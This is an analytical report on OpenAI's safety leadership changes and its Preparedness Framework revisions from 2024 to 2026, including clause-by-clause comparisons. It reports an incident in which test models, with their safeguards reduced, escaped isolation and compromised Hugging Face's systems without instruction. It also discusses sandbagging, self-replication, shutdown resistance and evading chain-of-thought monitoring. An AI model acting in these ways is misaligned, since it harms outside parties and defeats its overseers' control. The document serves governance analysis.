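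He also wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it planned to devote 20 percent of the computing power it "had secured by June 2023" to Superalignment. A critic writing for Lawfare described this more broadly, as 20 percent of the company's computing resources. The promised amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total later tripled, the team's promised share would fall below 7 percent. Leike's posts don't settle whether OpenAI broke the promise or kept it and the team still had too little computing power.

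Altman and Brockman replied on Saturday 18 May that making a new technology safe at the first attempt was hard, in a passage quoted by Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They said OpenAI had made the world more aware of the risks and opportunities of AGI, and they cited the Preparedness Framework as part of the company's effort to raise its safety work to match each new model. They added that there was no "proven playbook" and that they thought practical experience could help guide them. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* interpreted this as a preference for testing safety while building real products rather than anticipating a hypothetical superintelligence. Altman and Brockman did not address the point about computing power.

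After ending Superalignment, OpenAI kept the Preparedness team, and according to PYMNTS it made Schulman, another co-founder, the scientific lead for its alignment work. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the Lawfare critic's view that the best explanation for the end of Superalignment was that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. But the company clearly gave up a protected team with its own leaders and its own claim on computing power. Researchers spread across other groups may do the same work, but no senior person's job depends on getting resources for it.

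Altman and Brockman's reply may also help to explain why OpenAI didn't loosen its framework. They had just publicly cited the framework as evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously, so weakening it that summer would have confirmed Leike's criticism. A public resignation over a company's conduct can, in this way, protect its written policy for a while.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI had unveiled a new flagship model, GPT-4o, on 13 May, the day before the two departures became public. In July The Washington Post reported complaints from employees, most of them anonymous, that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Some said OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners on its safety process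 but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them.

The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested, since both described a compressed schedule and differed over whether it had harmed the tests. The framework did not settle the question because it set no minimum time for testing. A team could run every required test in a week, rush the difficult ones, and still comply.

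OpenAI tested GPT-4o before Leike and Sutskever left, so their departure can't have caused the hurry. If anything, the hurry contributed to their departure. Leike's complaint about products taking priority over safety fits what the employees described, although he did not say in his posts that he left because of this launch.

### New overseers and a new head of Preparedness

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May, two weeks after the resignations. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. Taylor chaired it, and the other members were Altman, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who had joined the board that spring. Altman was therefore helping to review decisions that the framework left to him.

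CNBC reported on 23 July that OpenAI had moved Mądry the previous week from running Preparedness to a research job. OpenAI told CNBC that the new job would still involve safety. Altman wrote that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng were taking over Preparedness as part of bringing the company's safety work together. The move was much quieter than Leike's resignation, but it did more to change who could influence the framework, because Mądry's team maintained the document and he had presented it to senators and reporters.

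Schulman left in August, less than three months after taking over alignment. He moved to Anthropic, where Leike had also gone. He said he wanted to focus on alignment research, and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Fortune listed seven other researchers who had left by then, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Schulman's exit counts as a leadership change because he headed the alignment work. The others don't appear to have led teams, so their departures count as staff losses, though losing that many experienced people may have done more damage than losing one manager.

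On 16 September OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman gave up his seat on the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor who had joined the board in August, became chairman. The committee could now delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. The board could already reverse a release decision under the beta framework, but the reform made that power easier to use by giving it to a small group that studied safety and did not include Altman, whose decisions it might overturn.

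Four months after Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, the company's formal oversight of releases was stronger than before, despite the departures. Public criticism probably contributed, though OpenAI presented the change as a result of the committee's own 90-day review. However, a committee of directors that meets occasionally cannot replace a research team, and its new powers did not restore the resources Leike had asked for. OpenAI also did not write the committee into the framework that year, so anyone who tracked only the framework's text would have missed the board's stronger role, as well as the loss of Superalignment.

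### Eleven months without a revision

OpenAI published the second version of the framework in mid-April 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered the reaction. By then, about eleven months had passed since Leike's last day, nine since Mądry's reassignment and eight since Schulman left. The main rule did not change in the meantime. In an update on its voluntary commitments dated 7 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated that it could "currently" deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation. OpenAI might have written "currently" because a rewrite was already under way, but it called the framework a living document and would probably have used the word anyway.

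The long gap is strong evidence against one version of the idea that departures weaken frameworks, namely that Leike or Sutskever had been blocking a looser draft and that OpenAI published it after they left. OpenAI would not have needed eleven months to publish a finished draft. Neither of them had the formal power to block one either, because the chief executive could amend the framework over any team's objections.

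The nine-month gap is much weaker evidence against a slow effect of the leadership change. Mądry's successors could plausibly have produced a new version in that time, but new models, competitors and laws could also have prompted the same rewrite. Only a comparison of the new wording with what Mądry and his successors are known to have wanted could distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, but until April 2025 its beta Preparedness Framework still told the Preparedness team to consult Superalignment about safeguards. The policy's provision for independent advice on dangerous models therefore lost part of its content. Correcting the name would have taken one line, so the delay is some evidence against the more mundane possibility that companies revise frameworks to keep up with their own reorganisations.

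## What happened at OpenAI before and after the April 2025 revision?

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, about three weeks after its head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to another job. Two other safety leaders had left in the previous six months. The new version loosened several rules and tightened others. According to OpenAI, Quiñonero Candela had helped to prepare it, so he is unlikely to have been delaying it.

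### The departures of late 2024

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on preparing for AGI and managed its AGI Readiness team. His last day was 25 October 2024, two days after he announced his departure. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that he wanted to publish more freely and be more impartial about the industry. He had already told the company's leaders where he thought the gaps were. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial.

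The team closed when he left. Its former economics group went to OpenAI's chief economist, and the remaining staff joined other teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, which Altman had announced a month earlier and OpenAI closed in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards. In a farewell message, she told colleagues that with Brundage and the team gone, she could pursue safe AGI more effectively from outside the company.

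Brundage is a borderline case in the count of safety leaders because his teams started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, in which people outside the company try to make a model misbehave, but also studied economics and regulation. Under the beta framework, Preparedness was to consult one of his teams, Policy Research, among others.

Lilian Weng, then vice-president of research and safety, is a clearer case. She had shared responsibility for Preparedness with Quiñonero Candela since July. AI News' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes* gives her last day as 15 November. She wrote that after seven years she was ready for something new, and that she had "extremely high confidence" in the safety systems team. She later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, and in mid-2026 The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to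 Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

Johannes Heidecke succeeded Weng as head of safety systems. WIRED reports that he took over in 2024 after she left, which would mean between mid-November and the end of December. He could have started a little earlier, because AI News describes Weng's leadership of the team as recent rather than current. He held the title by 26 April 2025, when the Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025) listed him under it, and he kept it until 2026.

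### The head of Preparedness moved first

On 14 April 2025 Quiñonero Candela posted on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. He had made the change "three weeks ago", after many years as a manager. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the post on 15 April. OpenAI released version 2 around noon that day, shortly after Obsolete asked it for comment.

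Counting back three weeks from his post puts his move on 24 March, 22 days before the revision. He was probably rounding, so 19 to 25 days is a safer estimate. Using the date of the post itself would understate the gap as one day. OpenAI also announced more responsibilities for three executives on 24 March (*Leadership updates*, 2025), so his move may have been part of a wider reshuffle.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Quiñonero Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new framework. The spokesperson also said the company had recently brought all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had led since about mid-February. Several teams now shared the Preparedness work. Agarwal's appointment also counts as a leadership change, because the group reviews proposed edits to the framework and its chair makes the group's final decisions.

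| Leadership change | Date | Lag to 15 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Leike leave | 14 and 16 May 2024 | 336 and 334 days |
| OpenAI reassigns Mądry | 15–21 July 2024 | 268–274 days |
| Schulman leaves | August 2024 | 227–257 days |
| Brundage leaves and AGI Readiness closes | 25 October 2024 | 172 days |
| Weng leaves | 15 November 2024 | 151 days |
| Heidecke becomes head of safety systems | Probably 15 November–31 December 2024 | 105–151 days |
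| Agarwal takes over the Safety Advisory Group | About mid-February 2025 | About 60 days |
| Quiñonero Candela leaves Preparedness | 21–27 March 2025 | 19–25 days |

The last row has by far the shortest lag, but it is weak evidence that his move caused the revision. A 21-page policy with new thresholds, reports and safeguards takes longer than three weeks to write, and he had worked on it himself. He may have changed jobs once the draft was nearly done. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If so, losing Mądry from that role nine months before the revision was more important.

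### The beta and version 2 compared

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the changes as a sharper focus on the most serious risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. The table compares the two texts using the coding rule described earlier.

| Clause | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked category | Outside the framework | Looser |
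| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked with biological and chemical weapons | Research category | Looser |
| Unknown dangers | A standing search for them | No separate process | Looser |
| Biological and chemical thresholds | More triggers, no fixed baseline year | Fewer triggers, baseline fixed at 2021 | Mixed |
| Critical level for hacking | Finds serious flaws across all software | Finds them in many well-defended critical systems | Stricter |
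| Critical level for autonomy and AI research | Copies itself in the wild, escapes, or does AI research alone | Outperforms human research scientists, or speeds up progress fivefold for months | Looser |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical | Clarifying |
| Research categories | None | Five | Mixed |
| Release rule | Medium risk or below after mitigation | High capability allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mixed |
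| Misaligned models used inside OpenAI | One sentence, for critical risk only | Safeguards before large-scale internal use, if the model is High for hacking | Stricter |
| Rivals' releases | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | Looser |
| Tests on models fine-tuned for misuse | Required | Depend on how much access users will have | Looser |
| Outside audits and yearly safety drills | Both promised | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks them warranted; drills "deprioritized" | Looser |
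| Safety Advisory Group | Advises, on the basis of the Preparedness team's reports | Oversees the whole framework; board has less say over its members | Mixed |
| Review of the framework | No fixed schedule | At least once a year | Stricter |

Seven of the fifteen rows are looser and three are stricter. These counts depend on how one divides the text into rows, so they can't show that the framework as a whole became weaker. The reasons behind the contested clauses matter more than the counts.

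### Persuasion and the other demoted risks

Under Version 2, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The beta had the same financial figure but referred only to "many individuals" rather than thousands. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that it would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

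In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected most strongly to this change. He accepted that people can often correct a harm after it begins, but thought persuasion might be an exception, because people who had been persuaded would no longer want to correct it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted several other critics, including Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the downgrade a mistake. Goldman and Kahn also spoke to a safety researcher outside OpenAI who found the downgrade reasonable, because the risk is vague and hard to test before release.

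In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, agreed with the removal but remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. OpenAI's argument works well for ordinary propaganda, which its staff can look for once a model is in use. It is weaker for the beta's critical level, which describes a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under the beta, OpenAI could not have released such a model, but monitoring would detect it only after release.

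OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category because, it explained, nobody can study them fully without classified information. Mowshowitz accepted this but disliked the same treatment for long-range autonomy (acting for long periods without human direction) and for models that copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI considered its understanding of these two threats too immature for formal thresholds. The other two research categories, models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that undermine their own safeguards, had no separate category in the beta.

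Mowshowitz also pointed out that one of the new warning signs for self-improving AI would appear late. A model reaches the Critical level if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, for instance four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. After three months, OpenAI would already have three new generations. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent better than human research scientists. But the beta's threshold was lower, since a model that could do AI research entirely alone would have reached it.

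Mowshowitz was only partly right that the biology thresholds had become stronger. Fixing the baseline at 2021 makes the rule stricter over time, but version 2 dropped two of the beta's triggers. The beta's high level had also covered a model that helped an expert develop a new threat, and its critical level had covered one that let anyone create a known threat.

### The release rule

Under the beta, OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards brought the remaining risk down to medium. Goldman and Kahn made the change sound larger than it was by reporting that OpenAI, having previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk, would now consider releasing "high risk" models. Mowshowitz called the new rule a large retreat, then conceded that it was "not a functional change".

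The main difference between the beta and Version 2 is how OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the beta, testers would repeat the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. A model that refused 99 of 100 dangerous questions would do very well on these tests, yet a user who found a way around the refusals could still get answers to all of them. Stein-Perlman considered the method deeply confused for this reason. Version 2 replaces it with a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a disaster could happen, the protection against each and the evidence that the protection works.

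This method is better, but its standard is vaguer. The Safety Advisory Group must judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Stein-Perlman noted that the framework never specifies how much assurance is enough. The rule is therefore stricter for a model whose refusals are easy to bypass, but looser for one that would have failed the repeated tests but whose monitoring satisfies the group.

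He was also pleased that OpenAI now considered the danger of staff using a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, inside the company. The beta had defined deployment as external release. But only the hacking category clearly triggers protections against this danger. A model that reached High for self-improvement would need tighter security against theft but no specific safeguards against misalignment, which is odd because self-improvement is the category most closely tied to losing control.

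### If a rival goes first

Version 2 allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the reduction, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

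Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Stein-Perlman approved of the clause. He didn't trust OpenAI to remain safer than its competitor, but he preferred a public promise to a silent reduction in safeguards, and thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Mowshowitz liked that OpenAI would have to admit the change, and wanted it to name the other company as well.

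All three have a point. If every developer adopted this clause, the most careless one could lower the standard for everybody, because the others would need to be only slightly more careful. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent that, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

In a less visible passage, the framework also lists the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor the Safety Advisory Group considers when it judges ordinary safeguards. That passage doesn't repeat the promise to tell the public. On this reading, OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without invoking the clause that critics argued about.

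### Promises OpenAI had not kept

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was referring to its promise to test versions of each model fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. Under version 2, testers use a model that rarely refuses requests, and fine-tune it if the expected access warrants it, such as when OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. The change log describes this as "more detail" on testing, which supports Mowshowitz's warning that the log is incomplete. Adler was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the document.

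According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had ignored both its promise about fine-tuned models and its promise of independent audits. He called the new audit wording "weaker but more honest". If he is right, these edits changed what outsiders could hold OpenAI to but had little effect on what its testers did.

OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests because it could now improve models without long new training runs, and so released them more often. According to Obsolete, the Financial Times had reported a week earlier that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson disputed that characterisation and pointed to the new framework. OpenAI can still use slower expert examinations, but the Safety Advisory Group decides when to ask for one.

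Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was worried by the timing and told Goldman and Kahn that companies might be deprioritising risks just as their models came closer to posing them. OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and gave this as a reason to plan its safeguards in more detail. But it also means that the old limits had done little to constrain the company until then, and that OpenAI rewrote them shortly before they would have started to.

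### Signs of the reorganisation in the text

The governance clauses are the most clearly connected to the leadership changes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the Preparedness team wrote the monthly reports, could ask for an urgent review, and was supposed to argue for new risk categories when it saw a need. Version 2 doesn't mention the team. The Safety Advisory Group now oversees the framework, approves the descriptions of each threat, and decides which models the framework covers. The beta had already created this group, although Obsolete presented it as new in version 2.

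The revision also changed the board's role. Under the beta, OpenAI's management would consult the board before appointing members of the group, and the board would automatically receive documents, including a monthly report. Version 2 omits the consultation and the monthly report, but it adds the board's Safety and Security Committee to the framework, with a right to demand information.

These edits closely match what OpenAI told Obsolete about its reorganisation, so the edits and the reorganisation were probably one plan. On 7 February 2025 OpenAI still described the Preparedness team as the group that identified and forecast dangerous capabilities. Agarwal took over the advisory group about a week later, Quiñonero Candela left in late March, and OpenAI published the revised framework in April. The reorganisation did not necessarily cause the rest of the revision, since moving authority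 from a team to a committee gave OpenAI no reason to drop persuasion or add a clause about rivals.

In two footnotes to version 2, OpenAI credits Anthropic's revised policy as the parallel for its new reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta's February 2025 framework as a partial source for the five conditions. Unless OpenAI had seen an early copy of Meta's text, it was still working on those conditions, which excluded persuasion, more than two months after Weng left and more than three months after Brundage did. This is good evidence against the idea that OpenAI had finished a looser draft and was waiting for either of them to leave. The same argument doesn't apply to Quiñonero Candela, who was still in his job then.

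### An empty post

Another OpenAI research leader, Andrea Vallone, left in late 2025, according to Gizmodo's timeline of the company's safety exits. Her exit doesn't count as a safety leadership change here because she worked on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, which the framework doesn't cover.

The more important vacancy was for head of Preparedness, which Altman advertised in late December 2025 at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new head's work would directly inform decisions about whether and how to release models. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman wrote that models were "starting to present some real challenges". He gave cyberattacks, biology and self-improving systems as examples, which match the three categories OpenAI had kept in version 2.

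News reports disagree about how long the post had been empty. Fortune named Mądry as the previous head, which would date the vacancy from July 2024. But Quiñonero Candela's LinkedIn profile called him the former Head of Preparedness, and SiliconANGLE also dated the gap from his departure. Counting from 24 March 2025, the post was empty for nine months before the advertisement and for about 316 days before OpenAI filled it. Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026) reported the appointment on 3 February. By comparison, OpenAI probably replaced Weng within 46 days.

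OpenAI may have abolished the job rather than left it vacant. In April 2025 it described an arrangement that sounded permanent, with the work divided among several teams, and did not mention a search for a successor in its reported comments. If it did abolish the job, it revived the role in December, and the vacancy lasted only about five weeks.

While the head of Preparedness post was empty, Agarwal's group assessed the safeguards. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter's four-person board committee had the authority to halt a launch. Version 2 gave the head of Preparedness no formal duties, so the vacancy broke none of its rules. Under the beta, a vacancy would have left nobody in charge of the team that wrote the monthly reports.

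Version 2 of the framework left a lot unfinished. OpenAI hadn't yet decided what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The research categories had no thresholds. A committee could review work on these gaps, but somebody still had to do that work. OpenAI published no third version in 2025. A full-time head might have produced one, or at least drawn more attention to the gaps.

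A vacancy can matter as much as a departure, but its effects are harder to find. If nobody is responsible for writing the next draft, a needed revision may never happen, and a list of revisions won't show that it's missing. The December advertisement suggests that OpenAI wanted one person in charge again, perhaps because dividing the job had worked badly or because more capable models had made it bigger.

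## What happened at OpenAI in 2026?

OpenAI filled the vacant head of Preparedness post on 3 February 2026. By late August it had lost its head of safety systems and put its safety teams under a research executive. According to the Financial Times, it had also disbanded the Preparedness team by then, which OpenAI denies. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework. No new version was known by early December, so none of the year's leadership changes can yet be paired with a revision.

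| Date in 2026 | Event | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | News that Dylan Scandinaro is joining from Anthropic as head of Preparedness | Appointment |
| February | OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team | Borderline team closure |
| 28 May | OpenAI publishes the Frontier Governance Framework | First edition of a second document |
| 10 July | WIRED reports that Johannes Heidecke is leaving and that safety will report to Mia Glaese | Departure, merger and interim appointment |
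| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
| End of July | OpenAI reportedly splits up the Preparedness team | Reorganisation; closure disputed |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that its Astra model may have reached the Critical level for hacking | New capability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that the Preparedness Framework will change | Announcement, not a revision |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | New capability |
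| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for training its most capable models | Rules outside the framework |
| 28 September–1 October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | Staff event, outside the count |

### February to May

When Scandinaro arrived, the Preparedness work had a single head again. New leaders may tend to rewrite the rules they inherit, and version 2 of the framework had left many gaps to fill. Ten months later, OpenAI had apparently still not published a new version, though Scandinaro may have drafted one.

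In the same month OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a borderline case like the closure of AGI Readiness.

On 28 May OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, its response to the Californian and European laws. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said the new document applies the relevant parts of it. The two frameworks have other differences besides their legal purpose.

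| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Dangers | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, except for manipulation |
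| Models | No legal computing threshold | Models that the two laws cover |
| Stage | Release, and development too at the Critical level | Release, and internal use in some cases |

A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would count as severe under the governance document but fall far below the threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The governance document also covers manipulation, 13 months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI's view had barely changed, as it set no tiers for manipulation and still argued that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

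Most of the other thresholds closely match those in the Preparedness Framework. The top tier for hacking repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, and the middle tier for biological weapons repeats the High one, including the 2021 baseline. The exception is loss of control. The governance document has tiers for this danger, which the Preparedness Framework mostly leaves to research categories without thresholds. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably avoid detection, even by people monitoring its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts on self-improvement.

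OpenAI described loss of control more specifically to regulators than it had in its own policy. But the governance document's chapter on mitigations commits OpenAI only to "appropriate" measures suited to the model, while the Preparedness Framework sets specific requirements for the High and Critical levels.

OpenAI did not change the Preparedness Framework's text in May, so the governance document counts as a new document rather than a revision. Counting it as a revision would give a lag of 114 days from Scandinaro's appointment, but the laws are enough to explain why the document appeared, even without a new head of Preparedness. Because the two documents overlap, if OpenAI rewrites its thresholds for hacking or biology, it will have to change both or leave them inconsistent.

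### Safety moves under research

On 10 July, WIRED reported the departure of Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems at OpenAI since late 2024. His work included testing models for the dangers covered by the company's safety framework. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. By Stan's count, OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years.

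A drawback of such a merger is that if a safety team wants to delay a training run and the researchers want to start it, the same executive now settles the dispute, and the chief executive may never hear of it. But safety staff who work closely with researchers can find out about a risky experiment sooner, which is relevant because OpenAI's worst incident of the year happened during an internal test.

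The merger did not formally change the procedure for revising the Preparedness Framework. Heidecke's right to propose changes to the governance document presumably passed to Jain.

Heidecke's exit is also harder to date than the WIRED report suggests. He was probably the head of safety who announced a departure in mid-August, because an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "head of safety" on 18 August. Heidecke may have stayed at the company for another month. OpenAI had already given his job to someone else, so 10 July is the better date for the end of his authority. Jain was probably also the head of safety who, according to Tomek Korbak, attended the meeting where Korbak lost his job.

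### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with safeguards reduced so that testers could see the models' full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they then compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

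OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on large training runs, which it considered riskier.

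The Preparedness Framework barely covers a case like this, so OpenAI could have followed it closely and still had the same accident. Version 2 deals mostly with what OpenAI must do before it releases a model. Its protections against misaligned models inside the company apply before large-scale internal use, and a capability test with reduced safeguards doesn't obviously count as that.

The available dates don't establish whether the break-in came before or after WIRED reported the news about Heidecke. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't give the day of the break-in. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) places it "weeks" before the end of July. If that means at least two weeks, the break-in happened between 1 and 17 July, anywhere from nine days before the WIRED report to seven days after it.

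### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Financial Times had reported by 17 August that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's account of the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people in charge of biological risk and hacking. Nobody appeared to have lost their job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned stock-market listing.

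OpenAI rejected the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

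Both accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which different people handle different risks. OpenAI says they all report to the head of safety. The spokesperson listed the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so each had someone in charge. The two sides disagree about whether people organised this way still form a team.

One way to settle this would be to find out whether anyone below Jain was still responsible for Preparedness as a whole. The spokesperson's statement doesn't mention Scandinaro or a head of Preparedness. Naming a head of Preparedness would have been an easy way to rebut the story, so the omission is weak evidence that the job had been eliminated or reduced. It is only weak because spokespeople often give short answers, and Scandinaro could have been one of the three unnamed leaders.

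If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI returned to the divided arrangement of 2025 less than six months after Scandinaro's appointment. A specialist in charge of each danger may well know more about it than a general head of Preparedness. The arrangement is weaker for dangers that span more than one specialty. An AI agent that hacks its way out of a test involves both cybersecurity and loss of control, and the spokesperson's list included no leader for loss of control.

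The event is best listed in the chronology as a reorganisation at the end of July, with the closure marked as disputed. OpenAI did not break a rule in the Preparedness Framework under either account, because version 2 of the framework gives the team no duties. But if OpenAI has abolished the post of head of Preparedness, the governance document's list of people who may propose changes is out of date.

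### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In early August, OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra and got much better hacking results than it had seen before. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

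A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only the goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

After more testing, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company also tested it on a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack on a hardened browser that let it run commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a file.

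In August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls and let other work continue, although its framework requires it to halt development of Critical models until it has worked out adequate safeguards. The company can reasonably argue that it only suspected at that stage that Astra was Critical, and that it was working out the safeguards by setting the new controls. But the framework contains no safeguards for the Critical level, so outsiders had no published standard to check this against.

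OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the most dangerous class it had defined. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra, a model in that class, on 3 September. It had not yet updated the framework, and the framework link in its *Path to Astra* still led to the April 2025 version. OpenAI applied the existing release rule, judging that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Zach Stein-Perlman had criticised this standard as too vague in 2025.

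The evidence for the safeguards was fairly good but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in tests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other protections, including automated filters and limits on who could use Astra for advanced security work, would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 percent of tests when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

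### What OpenAI promised on 18 August

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release and to suit more capable models and the environments where they operate. In the same post, it called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations, but it gave no date, draft or list of clauses and didn't explain who would write or approve the new text.

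News reports made the plan sound further along than OpenAI's written statement did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which covered a briefing for reporters the same day, reported that OpenAI was already "in the process of rewriting" the framework. The company may have told reporters more than it put in writing. The written statement commits OpenAI only to changing the framework at some point, which it could do by adding a few paragraphs.

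The framework's basic method dates from 2023, but OpenAI changed the framework substantially in April 2025. Axios and Constantin both describe most of it as dating from 2023, which is therefore misleading.

The post gives much more detail on changes OpenAI had already made. OpenAI now required stronger isolation for any research that runs code written by a model. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

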